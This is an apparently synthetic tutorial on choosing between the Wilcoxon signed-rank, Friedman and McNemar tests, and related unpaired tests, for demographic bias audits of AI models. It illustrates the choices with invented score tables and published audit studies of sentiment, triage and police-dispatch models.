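# Choosing between the Friedman, Wilcoxon signed-rank and McNemar tests in bias audits

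## What a bias audit compares and what a significance test adds

A bias audit checks whether an AI model's output changes when the demographic group in an input changes and the rest of the input stays the same. Auditors use the same design to compare several models on one set of inputs, or to compare languages, for example by checking whether a model rates the Spanish translation of a review lower than the English original. The data are matched because every item has a result under each group, language or model. Statisticians published three tests for matched data between 1937 and 1947. The choice among them depends mostly on how many conditions the audit compares and whether it records scores or yes/no outcomes. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two sets of scores, the Friedman test compares three or more, and McNemar's test compares two sets of yes/no outcomes.

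### The audit table

Each row of the table, which statisticians call a block, is one item, such as a sentence template. Each column is a condition, which can be a group, a language or a model. With only two columns, a row is a matched pair. The cells hold either scores (numbers, such as the predicted probability that a text is positive) or labels (categories, such as accept or reject).

Current audits can fill very large tables. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in language models, has 1,200 base prompts, each in five versions (Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular), so the table for each model has 1,200 rows and five columns. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five language models 9,346 descriptions of emergency patients, once with the patient as a woman and once as a man, and asked for an urgency level from 1 (resuscitation) to 5 (non-urgent). Comparing the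 genders within a single model takes a table of 9,346 rows and two columns, while comparing the models takes a table with one column per model.

### Counterfactual pairs

The two descriptions of one patient form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the group they mention. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of replacing "boy" with "girl" in "The conversation with that boy was irritating". Using "woman" instead of "girl" would also change the person's age, "lady" would change the register and "sister" the relationship, so nobody could tell which change had moved the score. The gap for an item is the score under one condition minus the score under the other. A model without gender bias should show a gap of zero, or at least gaps with no consistent direction across many such pairs.

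Swapping the group word does not work in every sentence. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial content filters, requires that both versions carry the same or a neutral meaning, and that the group word not interact in some special way with the rest of the sentence. A sentence about fasting during Ramadan fails the second condition if "Muslim" becomes "Hindu". Auditors therefore exclude such items. Young and Matthews left 22 of their 9,368 original descriptions unpaired because the descriptions concerned pregnancy, the prostate and similar sex-specific complaints.

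### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Later corpora of this kind mostly build on *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018), which generated sentences from eleven short English templates. Seven have a slot for a person and a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with <person> was <emotional situation word>". The other four are neutral, such as "I saw <person> in the market". The person could be a phrase ("my daughter", "my son") or one of forty first names, ten each for African American women (such as Ebony), African American men (Alonzo), European American women (Amanda) and European American men (Adam). Filling the slots in every combination gave the 8,640 sentences of the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

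Kiritchenko and Mohammad then used it to audit systems from a 2018 competition. Fifty teams had entered systems that predicted the intensity of anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the text is) in tweets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The organisers also asked the teams to run their systems on a second test set, and disclosed what it was only after the competition. That produced 219 submissions.

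For race, they took each combination of template and emotion word and averaged a system's scores separately over the African American names and the European American names, which gave one pair of averages per combination. Seven templates with twenty emotion words each, plus the four neutral templates, make 144 pairs per system. For gender, they kept the noun phrases separate and had 1,584 pairs. On each set of pairs they ran a paired t-test, which divides the average gap by an estimate of how much that average would vary from sample to sample. Because two tests on each of 219 submissions make 438 tests, they lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05/438, about 0.0001.

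The race results came out as follows, in numbers of submissions:

| Task | Higher scores for African American names | Higher scores for European American names | No significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Of the 219 submissions, 186 had a significant race gap. The direction follows a stereotype, with more anger, fear and sadness for African American names and more joy and positivity for European American ones. The gaps were small. Among systems with a significant difference, the average gap was 0.03 or less on the 0-to-1 scale for gender, and smaller for race. The largest gap on any single pair was 0.34, in the gender comparison. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open whether a consistent gap of 0.03 does harm once a system is in use.

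Counterfactual corpora have since spread beyond English. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (Câmara, Taneja and colleagues, 2022) made Spanish and Arabic versions, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues added Japanese, Chinese and German. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) and *BTC-SAM* (2025) use a language model to swap the group terms.

### Ten templates and three means

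Suppose a model scores ten sentence templates from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). It scores each template three times, once with a member of group A named in it, once with a member of group B, and once with a member of group C.

| Template | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 78 | 75 |
| 2 | 64 | 65 | 60 |
| 3 | 71 | 65 | 68 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| 5 | 55 | 47 | 50 |
| 6 | 43 | 46 | 40 |
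| 7 | 77 | 70 | 66 |
| 8 | 38 | 33 | 30 |
| 9 | 69 | 60 | 58 |
| 10 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| **Mean** | **67.4** | **62.7** | **61.2** |

The means alone are enough to show, without any test, that the model favoured group A on these ten sentences, by 4.7 points over B and 6.2 over C. But the auditor wants to know how the model treats the groups beyond these ten, in sentences nobody has written yet. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Another draw of ten templates would give other means, and the three means above don't show how different those might be.

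Group A outscores group C in all ten templates, by 3 to 11 points. It outscores group B in eight and scores lower in templates 2 and 6. Group B outscores group C in seven.

Keeping the rows together also removes a great deal of noise. Scores in column A run from 38 to 90, and beside a spread like that a difference of 4.7 looks trivial. The spread comes from the templates, though: template 8 scores low for every group and template 4 scores high for every group. Miller's formula for the variance of a gap shows what happens on subtraction:

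Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the two columns rise and fall together, as they do here (their correlation is 0.97). Treating A and B as unrelated samples gives a standard error for the average gap (its typical variation from one sample of templates to another) of about 7.7 points, while working from the difference in each row gives 1.35. The average gap of 4.7 points is 0.6 standard errors in the first calculation and 3.5 in the second, which is why audits of matched data call for paired tests.

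### What a significance test adds

Chance can affect an audit through the choice of templates and through the model, which may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Nemotron-3-Super, one of the five models in the triage audit, gave different urgency levels to the two members of 43.8% of its pairs. Most of that apparent reaction to gender may well be instability, because the rate was 63.5% when Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and gender, which should leave both members of a pair with identical text. Removing the same details lowered Gemini-3-Flash's rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% that Young and Matthews measured when they sent that model the same inputs twice, so the patient details were driving the changes in its answers.

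A significance test measures how easily accidents of this sort could produce the observed result by themselves. It starts from a null hypothesis, a statement of no difference that the test can reject. The null hypothesis varies from test to test; Kiritchenko and Mohammad's was that the true mean gap is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

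The invented table allows a crude significance test by hand. If the group made no difference, each gap would be as likely to favour C as A, and the ten templates would behave like ten tosses of a fair coin. For A against C, all ten gaps fall on the same side, which happens in 2 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so p is about 0.002. For A against B, the split is eight to two, and a split at least that uneven happens in 112 of the 1,024 sequences, so p is about 0.11. At the usual 0.05 threshold, only the difference between A and C is significant.

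A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which in a bias audit means announcing bias in a model that has none. The significance threshold controls how often this happens. An auditor who always rejects below 0.05 will make the error in at most 5% of the audits where the null hypothesis is true, provided the test's other assumptions hold. The opposite mistake is missing a difference that exists. The probability that a test detects a difference of a given size is called its power, and it grows with the number of items. On all 1,584 gender pairs, 31 of the 36 valence submissions in the 2018 study had a significant gender gap. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated the analysis for the same systems on the 44 pairs without emotion words, the test had less power and the number fell to 5, even though the average gaps were slightly larger.

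Whether a gap is significant depends on its consistency as well as its size. In the anger task, the twelve submissions with no significant gender gap had larger gaps than the rest, about 0.04 in each direction against 0.01 to 0.02. But their gaps favoured women in some sentences and men in others, so they largely cancelled out.

People often misread p-values, and training only partly prevents this. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found widespread errors in every group. The most common error is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.002 for A against C does not mean the model has a 0.2% chance of being fair, because the calculation assumes that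 it is fair. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add that the calculation depends on every other assumption in the analysis too, so a small p-value may equally result from badly chosen items or from an auditor who ran many analyses and reported the best one.

A small p-value also does not mean that the gap is large. *EconEvals* (2025) varied the user's name in a test of how language models trade off money now against money later. One model's implied interest rate averaged 13.0% with women's names and 12.3% with men's. The difference was statistically significant, but few users would notice it.

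### Why ranks

Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a t-test, which works on the average gap and needs that average to follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. By the central limit theorem, it usually does when there are many items, even if the individual scores are not normally distributed. With ten templates this is less certain, because model scores are bounded and can be badly skewed. A sentence that scores 98 out of 100, for example, can gain only two more points. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models that graded mathematical solutions from 1 to 10 put most of their scores near 10. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude's ratings hardly varied, and rank tests replaced the planned t-tests as the main analysis after a normality check failed.

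Other scores are only ordinal, which means they rank cases without measuring the distance between levels. The step from urgency level 1 to level 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, yet an average gap treats them as equal. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) uses the Friedman and Wilcoxon tests on its scores for this reason.

Rank tests replace the numbers with their order. The Friedman test ranks the scores within each row, so 82, 78, 75 in template 1 and 90, 88, 85 in template 4 count the same. The Wilcoxon test ranks the gaps between A and B by size. The largest is the 10 points in template 10. If it were 40, the average gap would rise from 4.7 to 7.7, but the rank of that gap would stay the same. The Wilcoxon test also uses the relative size of the gaps, whereas the coin-toss count gives a gap of 1 the same weight as a gap of 10. But it requires that the gaps themselves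 can be ordered, which is a stronger assumption about a 1-to-5 scale than the Friedman test makes.

A t-test can still be reasonable. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) note in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* that tests which assume a distribution have more power when the assumption is right. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses paired t-tests for averages over many items, and a rerun with the Wilcoxon test changed the results in only one of three analyses. Câmara and colleagues instead fitted a regression model designed for outcomes between 0 and 1. For a few dozen templates with scores that are bounded or cluster at a few values, rank tests are the safer default. But they don't correct for how the auditor picked the templates, and Greenland and colleagues point out that "non-parametric" methods, which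 include rank tests, depend on random sampling or randomisation as much as any others.

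## Choosing the test from the design and the type of output

An auditor can pick the test before running the model by answering four questions. Does the model see the same items under every condition? Is its output a score, an ordered category or a yes/no label? Does the audit compare two conditions or more than two? What counts as one independent observation? All four concern the design, so the auditor has no reason to try several tests and keep the smallest p-value.

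### Matched and unmatched data

A counterfactual audit produces matched data by design, but records of real people don't come matched. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its model wrongly turns down good borrowers more often when they are women, and it has the records of 500 female and 700 male applicants. Each applicant appears once, under one gender. The first woman in the file has no counterpart among the men, who differ from her in income, debts and much else, so there is no gap to compute. The bank could pair women with men in file order, but another order would give different gaps, and 200 men would be left over. All three tests need matched data, so none of them can compare the model's error rates for these men and women. Even McNemar's test, which compares two error rates, requires both rates to come from the same cases.

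Unmatched data need different tests. For two sets of scores, the Mann-Whitney test ranks all the scores in a single list and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The Kruskal-Wallis test does the same for three or more groups. For yes/no outcomes, the chi-squared test compares the counts in each group with the counts expected if the rates were equal, and Fisher's exact test replaces it when the counts are small. A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and records how often the shuffled data show a gap at least as large as the real one.

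Shuffling group labels can mislead when the groups differ in composition, as DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*. They simulated two groups of 200 people and a model that misses 10% of the positive cases in each group, so the two false-negative rates are equal. About 80% of group A are positive cases, against 20% of group B. A plain permutation test at the 5% level found a difference in 12.2% of the simulations. Group A's rate rests on about 160 positive cases and group B's on about 40, so the difference between the rates has a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points. Shuffling leaves about 100 positive cases in each group, which lowers the standard error to about 4.2 points. The shuffled gaps therefore understate how much the real gap varies by chance. Dividing each gap by its own estimated standard error, which statisticians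 call studentizing, reduced the false alarms to 4.9%.

An auditor can form matched pairs from different people. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* (2019) applies a version of McNemar's test to pairs made of one treated and one untreated unit. A bank could likewise pair each woman with a man of similar income and debts. The result would be only as good as the choice of characteristics used for pairing, and the test would exclude applicants without a close counterpart.

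The opposite mistake is to treat matched data as unmatched. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the number of items needed under each approach for 40 pairs of language models. A formula for unmatched samples required a median of 2.15 times as many items as McNemar's test. In theory, this ratio is 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two columns. For groups A and B in the invented table, the correlation is 0.97, so the ratio is about 33.

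*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) ignores the pairing in some of its comparisons and accepts the wider intervals as the cautious choice. That choice is cautious when claiming that one model beats another, but not in a bias audit, where a less sensitive test makes a biased model more likely to pass.

If a developer publishes only the overall accuracy of two models, an auditor has to use an unmatched test, because nobody can tell which items each model got right. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes unmatched tests for this situation. Missing cells are a milder problem. In *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026), some models failed to produce a valid file for some prompts. The Friedman test needs complete rows, so the study used the Skillings-Mack test, which ranks whatever values each row contains.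 Refusals also leave missing cells in a bias audit, but an auditor should first check whether the model refuses more often for one group, since that would itself be a finding.

### Both kinds of data in one study

A single audit may need both kinds of test. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write explanations of automated decisions, such as a refused loan, for 100 rejected people in each of four datasets. They generated each explanation with the person's protected attributes (gender, age, race and the like) disclosed, withheld, or swapped for another value. From these versions they drew five comparisons and chose the test for each by asking whether the same people stood on both sides:

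| Comparison, with gender as the example | Same people on both sides? | Yes/no measures | Numeric measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men, gender disclosed | No | Chi-squared or Fisher | Mann-Whitney |
| Women against men, gender withheld | No | Chi-squared or Fisher | Mann-Whitney |
| Gender disclosed against withheld, within one group | Yes | McNemar | Wilcoxon |
| True gender against swapped gender | Yes | McNemar | Wilcoxon |
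| Men relabelled as women against actual women | No | Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel | Van Elteren |

The tests in the last row are stratified. They sort the explanations by the other attributes shown in the prompt, compare the two sides within each stratum, and pool the results. This keeps a difference due to age or health, for example, from being mistaken for one due to gender.

Two of the results show why the distinction matters. In a dataset on promotions, GPT-4o-mini had to state whether the most important feature had counted for or against the employee. It got this right for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older ones. In a dataset on law school admissions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role to 38% of explanations for non-white applicants and 12% for white ones. Both differences were significant in unmatched tests. But when Van den Bulck and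 colleagues relabelled the young employees as older, the model's accuracy only changed from 34% to 32%, whereas relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut the disclaimers from 38% to 10%. The unmatched tests could not have shown that the age gap came from the employees' work experience, which the model tended to misread, while the race gap came from the label.

The first gap still matters because young employees did receive worse explanations. An auditor interested in outcomes for real people needs the unmatched comparison, while the matched one isolates the model's response to the group label.

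### Output and number of conditions

Many systems produce both a score and a yes/no label, which they get by applying a cut-off to the score. Testing the scores can give a different result from testing the labels. If the model in the invented table labels a text positive at 50 points or more, groups A and B get different labels only in template 5, where A scores 55 and B scores 47, so the average gap of 4.7 points barely shows in the labels. Scores are usually more sensitive, but labels are closer to what happens to people when the system acts on the decision alone. The auditor should choose one as the main outcome in advance.

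Ordered categories, such as the urgency levels in the triage audit, call for the same tests as scores. The Wilcoxon test requires that the gaps between two conditions can be ranked. An auditor who doubts this for an ordered scale can use the sign test, which is the coin-toss count from the previous section. Outputs with more than two unordered categories, such as "approve", "reject" and "ask for documents", fit none of the three tests directly. The simplest remedy is to reduce them to one yes/no question, such as whether the model rejected the applicant.

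The number of conditions matters because it determines how many pairs there are to compare. Three groups make three pairs, and the five religious versions in *MIRAGE* make ten. Testing every pair at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive, so auditors usually run one overall test first and compare pairs afterwards. The overall test is Friedman for scores and, for yes/no labels, Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more conditions. If the auditor planned only one comparison from the start, the test for two conditions is enough.

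### What counts as one observation

All these tests treat the rows as independent, and the number of rows can be far smaller than the number of model outputs. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into about a thousand sentence templates per task. With 16 models, three languages and four prompt formats, this produced 1.9 billion outputs. At that size almost any gap would be significant, so they averaged each entity's outputs into a single bias score before testing. A test on the politicians has at most 984 observations. Counting repeated measurements of the same thing as separate observations is an error called pseudoreplication.

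Elbouanani and colleagues then used the Wilcoxon test when the same entities appeared under two settings, such as English and Chinese prompts, and the Mann-Whitney test when comparing different cohorts, such as male and female politicians. On a scale where zero is the average entity, female politicians averaged 0.075 and male politicians −0.019, a significant difference. They also list the comparison of base models with instruction-tuned ones (models given further training to follow instructions) under Mann-Whitney, which looks wrong. Both kinds of model scored the same entities, so the Wilcoxon test would have suited the comparison better.

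Elbouanani and colleagues averaged over the templates, which left one number for each politician, so male and female politicians are unmatched even though they all went through the same templates. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had data of the same form, with first names instead of politicians, but they averaged over the names and tested the sentences as matched pairs. Either choice can be right, but the results generalise differently. A significant gap should extend to other politicians if politicians are the unit, and to new sentences about the same names if sentences are the unit. The 2018 race result therefore rests on twenty names per race, and the test did not account for how much other names might differ.

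Repeated runs of one prompt raise the same issue. According to *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits of clinical AI agents, the exact McNemar test is valid with one run per case and condition if the cases are independent. More runs can reduce the noise in each cell, but the auditor should combine them, by averaging scores or taking the majority label, so that each case still contributes one row.

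### The police-dispatch audit

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave eleven models transcripts of emergency calls and asked for a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (immediate specialised response). They wrote two versions of each of 15 scenarios. In the five on religious appearance, for example, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. Each model received each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 answers. To vary the wording, they surrounded the transcript with one of ten pairs of opening and closing phrases, using each pair three times. For every combination of model, scenario and language, they then compared the 30 priorities for one version with the 30 for the other using an independent-samples t-test, a test for unmatched data.

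Repeated runs can justify such a test if a model's answers vary at random and the seventh run of one version is unrelated to the seventh run of the other. The two sets of 30 are then separate samples of the model's behaviour on two prompts. But in this audit both versions had the same opening and closing phrases in each round, so the rounds are matched. Guey and colleagues also set the models' randomness (the temperature) to zero and attribute the remaining variation to the phrases. If they are right, three runs with the same phrases give the same result and count as one observation, which leaves 10 observations per version instead of 30.

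Ignoring the matching usually makes a test less sensitive, while counting copies makes it too sensitive. Let ρ be the correlation between the two versions' priorities across the ten pairs of phrases, and suppose both versions have the same variance σ². The true variance of the average gap is then 2σ²(1 − ρ)/10, but the t-test assumes it is 2σ²/30, so the true variance is 3(1 − ρ) times the assumed one. The two errors cancel if ρ is 2/3. If ρ is zero, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about a quarter of the time.

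The effect can be large. Suppose a model gives the neutral version priority 3 with all ten pairs of phrases, and gives the other version priority 4 with four pairs and 3 with six. With three copies of each result, the independent-samples t-test gives a p-value below 0.0001. A paired t-test on the ten pairs gives 0.04, and the sign test, with four differences in one direction and six ties, gives 0.125.

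Some repeats probably differed. If they had all been identical, each average gap would be the mean of ten whole numbers and so a multiple of 0.1, but Guey and colleagues report averages such as 0.967 and −1.667. The effective number of observations is therefore probably between ten and thirty. The largest gaps, such as Claude's drop of 1.667 levels when a man loitering near a monument was described as Muslim, would very likely remain significant in a paired test, but the smaller gaps need retesting.

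Even a correct paired test on these runs would generalize only to new phrasings of one call. For a claim about religious appearance in emergency calls, the unit of analysis should generally be the scenario, and there are five scenarios per category. With five matched pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for the sign test or the Wilcoxon test is 2/32, or about 0.06, so neither could reach significance at 0.05, however large the gaps. Adding scenarios would have helped this audit more than running each one 30 times.

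### Published decision trees

Dror and colleagues provide a decision tree for choosing a test. If the test statistic follows a known distribution, they recommend a parametric test such as the t-test. Otherwise, the choice depends on the size of the dataset. For small datasets, they recommend a permutation test or the bootstrap, which resamples the items with replacement to see how much the result varies. For large datasets, they recommend tests that need no resampling, including Wilcoxon and McNemar.

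"Small" here means small enough for the computation to be practical. In its survey of published work, the same paper counts using the bootstrap on a small test set as a mistake, because a few items may represent the population poorly. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all cases with fewer than 100 items. For an audit with a few dozen templates, the better choice within that branch is a permutation test that randomly flips the signs of the gaps.

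The tree was designed to check whether a new algorithm beats an old one on the same test set, and its main limits for audits follow from that purpose. Such comparisons always have matched data and two conditions, so the tree has no branch for real applicants in different groups or for a third group. The accompanying survey of tests omits the Friedman test and says that Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to more than two classes, when it extends it to more than two conditions. The hypotheses are also one-sided (the new algorithm is better), while an audit should normally be able to detect bias in either direction. Dror and colleagues acknowledge that language datasets rarely consist of independent observations, but leave that problem open.

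Dror and Reichart's *Appendix* (2018) recommends tests by evaluation measure, but its entry for McNemar's test could mislead an auditor. The entry describes a table of one algorithm's true and false positives and negatives. Applied to that table, the test would check whether the algorithm makes as many false positives as false negatives, not whether groups differ.

Newer guides start with the type of output. For 15 to 100 matched items, Arawjo's decision tree uses a variant of McNemar's test for a single comparison of yes/no outcomes and Wilcoxon for a single comparison of numeric scores. The accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would report none for the ten invented templates. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) has similar rules but uses the paired t-test for roughly normal scores from more than 30 items. Both assume matched data, so an auditor still has to check for matching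 first.

The table below combines the answers. Its rows for scores also apply to ordered categories. Each row of data should be one independent observation.

| What the audit compares | Same items under every condition | Different items or people in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of scores | Wilcoxon signed-rank | Mann-Whitney, or a studentized permutation test |
| Three or more sets of scores | Friedman | Kruskal-Wallis |
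| Two sets of yes/no labels | McNemar | Chi-squared (Fisher's exact test for small counts), or a studentized permutation test |
| Three or more sets of yes/no labels | Cochran's Q | Chi-squared |

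## Comparing two sets of scores: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Frank Wilcoxon's *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (1945) introduced two rank-based tests as a quicker alternative to t-tests, one for unpaired measurements (equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test) and one for paired measurements. The paired test, called the signed-rank test, takes the difference between the two scores in each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size, and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. If a model treats two groups alike, large differences should favour each group about equally often.

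### The calculation

In the invented table, group A leads group B by 4.7 points on average. These are the ten gaps in order of size:

| Template | Gap (A − B) | Rank | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 1 | B |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | A |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | A |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | A |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | A |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | A |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | A |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | A |

The ranks of the gaps that favour A add up to 51, and those that favour B add up to 4. Together they make 55, which is n(n + 1)/2 for n = 10 gaps.

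If the group made no difference, each gap would be as likely to be negative as positive, whatever its size. Ten gaps have 1,024 possible patterns of signs, all equally likely. In seven of them the negative ranks add up to 4 or less: no negative gaps, one negative gap with rank 1, 2, 3 or 4, or two negative gaps with ranks 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. Seven mirror-image patterns are equally extreme in B's favour, so the exact two-sided p-value is 14/1,024, or 0.014.

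For larger audits, software often uses a normal approximation. Under the null hypothesis, the positive rank sum has mean n(n + 1)/4 and variance n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. With ten gaps, the mean is 27.5 and the standard deviation is 9.81, so a sum of 51 lies 2.40 standard deviations above the mean and p is 0.017. A continuity correction, which moves the sum half a point towards the mean, gives 0.019. The approximation improves quickly as the number of gaps grows. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library, includes an example from Wilcoxon's paper that uses the height differences of 15 pairs of corn plants. The exact p-value is 0.0413 and the approximate one is 0.0409.

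Gaps of equal size share the average of the ranks they would otherwise take. If gaps of 3, 3 and −3 would take ranks 4, 5 and 6, each gets rank 5. On a coarse scale, these ties can remove most of the information that the ranks add to the signs of the gaps. If a model rates urgency from 1 to 5 and a swap never moves the rating by more than one level, all the nonzero gaps have the same rank and the exact Wilcoxon test gives the same p-value as the sign test.

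### Consistency and size of the gap

The rank-biserial correlation measures how unequal the two rank sums are by dividing their difference by their total, here (51 − 4)/55 = 0.85. It is 1 if every gap favours A, −1 if every gap favours B, and 0 if the sums are equal. Some papers use the same name for the number of positive gaps minus the number of negative gaps, divided by the total number of gaps. This formula uses only the signs of the gaps and gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60 for the same data, so an auditor should state which formula a report uses.

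Neither number is in points on the model's scale, but the Hodges-Lehmann estimate is. It is the median of the averages of all possible pairs of gaps, including each gap paired with itself. Ten gaps give 55 averages, and their median is 5.0 points. The estimate belongs with the Wilcoxon test because the positive rank sum equals the number of these averages above zero, which is 51. The same averages also give a confidence interval. The ninth-smallest is 1.5 and the ninth-largest is 8.0, so a 95% interval for the typical gap runs from 1.5 to 8.0 points.

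### The sign test and the paired t-test

Three tests of the same ten gaps give three p-values:

| Test | What it uses | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Direction of each gap | 0.109 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Direction and rank of each gap | 0.014 |
| Paired t-test | Average gap and its standard error | 0.007 |

The sign test uses only the fact that eight gaps favour A and two favour B. It would give the same result if the two exceptions were the largest gaps in the table, but they are among the three smallest, which the Wilcoxon test takes into account.

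The Wilcoxon test and the t-test differ here for another reason. The sizes of the gaps are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, so ranking changes nothing and both tests work from the same numbers. But the Wilcoxon test compares the result with those from all 1,024 possible patterns of signs, while the t-test compares it with what normally distributed gaps would produce. If the gaps are normally distributed, the t-test's assumption gives it a little more power. In large samples, the Wilcoxon test then needs about 5% more items than the t-test to detect the same gap, and the sign test needs nearly 60% more.

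One extreme gap can reverse which test gives the smaller p-value. If the gap in template 10 were 40 points instead of 10, the Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.014, but the t-test's would rise to 0.07, because the outlier increases the standard error proportionally more than the average. The textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Rank Based Tests* says the Wilcoxon test should do better on symmetric data with heavy tails or outliers.

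### Assumptions

The gaps must be independent of one another, and it must make sense to rank them by size, which depends on the scale. Suppose a swap raises the predicted probability that a text is positive from 0.50 to 0.60 for one text and from 0.90 to 0.98 for another. The first gap is larger in probability (0.10 against 0.08). In log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers compute their scores, the second is about four times as large (1.69 against 0.41). The Wilcoxon test can therefore give different results for the same model depending on which scale the auditor records. The sign test gives the same result on either scale because it uses only which text in each pair scored higher.

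Whether the test needs the third assumption, symmetry, depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. If the two groups are interchangeable to the model, A − B has the same distribution as B − A, so the gaps are symmetric about zero. A test of the claim that the group makes no difference therefore needs no extra symmetry assumption. But many reports present a significant result as evidence that the median gap differs from zero. That conclusion requires the gaps to be symmetric about their centre, whether or not the centre is zero.

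The Wilcoxon test can give a small p-value even when the data give no reason to think that the median gap differs from zero. In a second invented example, a model scores 30 templates. Group A scores lower than group B by less than 2 points in 15 of them, and higher by 10 to 20 points in the other 15. Half the gaps are below zero and half are above it, so the sign test's p-value is 1. In the Wilcoxon test, the small negative gaps take ranks 1 to 15, which add up to 120, and the large positive gaps take ranks 16 to 30, which add up to 345. The p-value is about 0.02.

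The Wilcoxon test correctly detects that the group affects this model's scores, but it would be wrong to report that group A usually scores higher, since it does so in only half the templates.

Asymmetry can also make the test miss a difference. If A scores slightly lower in 22 templates and much higher in the other 8, the rank sums are nearly balanced at 253 and 212, and the Wilcoxon p-value is about 0.67. The sign test gives 0.016, because 22 of 30 is a clear majority. A plot of the gaps shows both patterns. An auditor should describe the two sets of templates separately when the gaps are this lopsided, because no single centre represents them.

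### Zero gaps

A model that ignores the group word gives both versions of a sentence the same score. In the triage audit by Young and Matthews, Gemini-3-Flash gave the same urgency level to both members of 88% of its pairs. Wilcoxon did not explain how to handle these zero differences in his 1945 paper, and the available rules can give very different answers.

Suppose the auditor adds 90 templates to the original ten and the model scores A and B identically in all of them:

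| Rule | Treatment of the 90 zeros | Ranks of the other ten gaps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the zeros | Remove them before ranking | 1 to 10 | 0.014 |
| Pratt's rule | Rank them, then leave their ranks out of both sums | 91 to 100 | 0.025 |
| Split the zeros | Rank them, then add half of their ranks to each sum | 91 to 100 | about 0.31 |

Wilcoxon later recommended dropping the zeros. The procedure then tests whether the swap tends to favour A when it does change the score. The 90 unchanged templates do not affect the result.

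Pratt's rule uses the same ten templates but gives less weight to the size of their gaps. With ranks from 91 to 100, the gaps all count almost equally, so the number of gaps in each direction matters most, and size matters only between patterns with the same number of negative gaps. A result at least as strongly in favour of A has no negative gaps, one negative gap of any size, or two that are at least as small as the actual two. There are 13 such patterns, and doubling that number gives a p-value of 26/1,024.

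Splitting the zeros counts the unchanged templates as evidence that the model is even-handed, so the test becomes one of whether A is ahead across all 100 templates. It adds the same amount to both rank sums, so the difference between them is the same as under Pratt's rule. The p-value rises because the usual variance formula treats all 100 ranks as if they could have fallen on either side. The standard correction for ties lowers the p-value from 0.31 to 0.27. If the auditor instead flips only the signs of the ten nonzero gaps, the p-value is 0.025, as under Pratt's rule.

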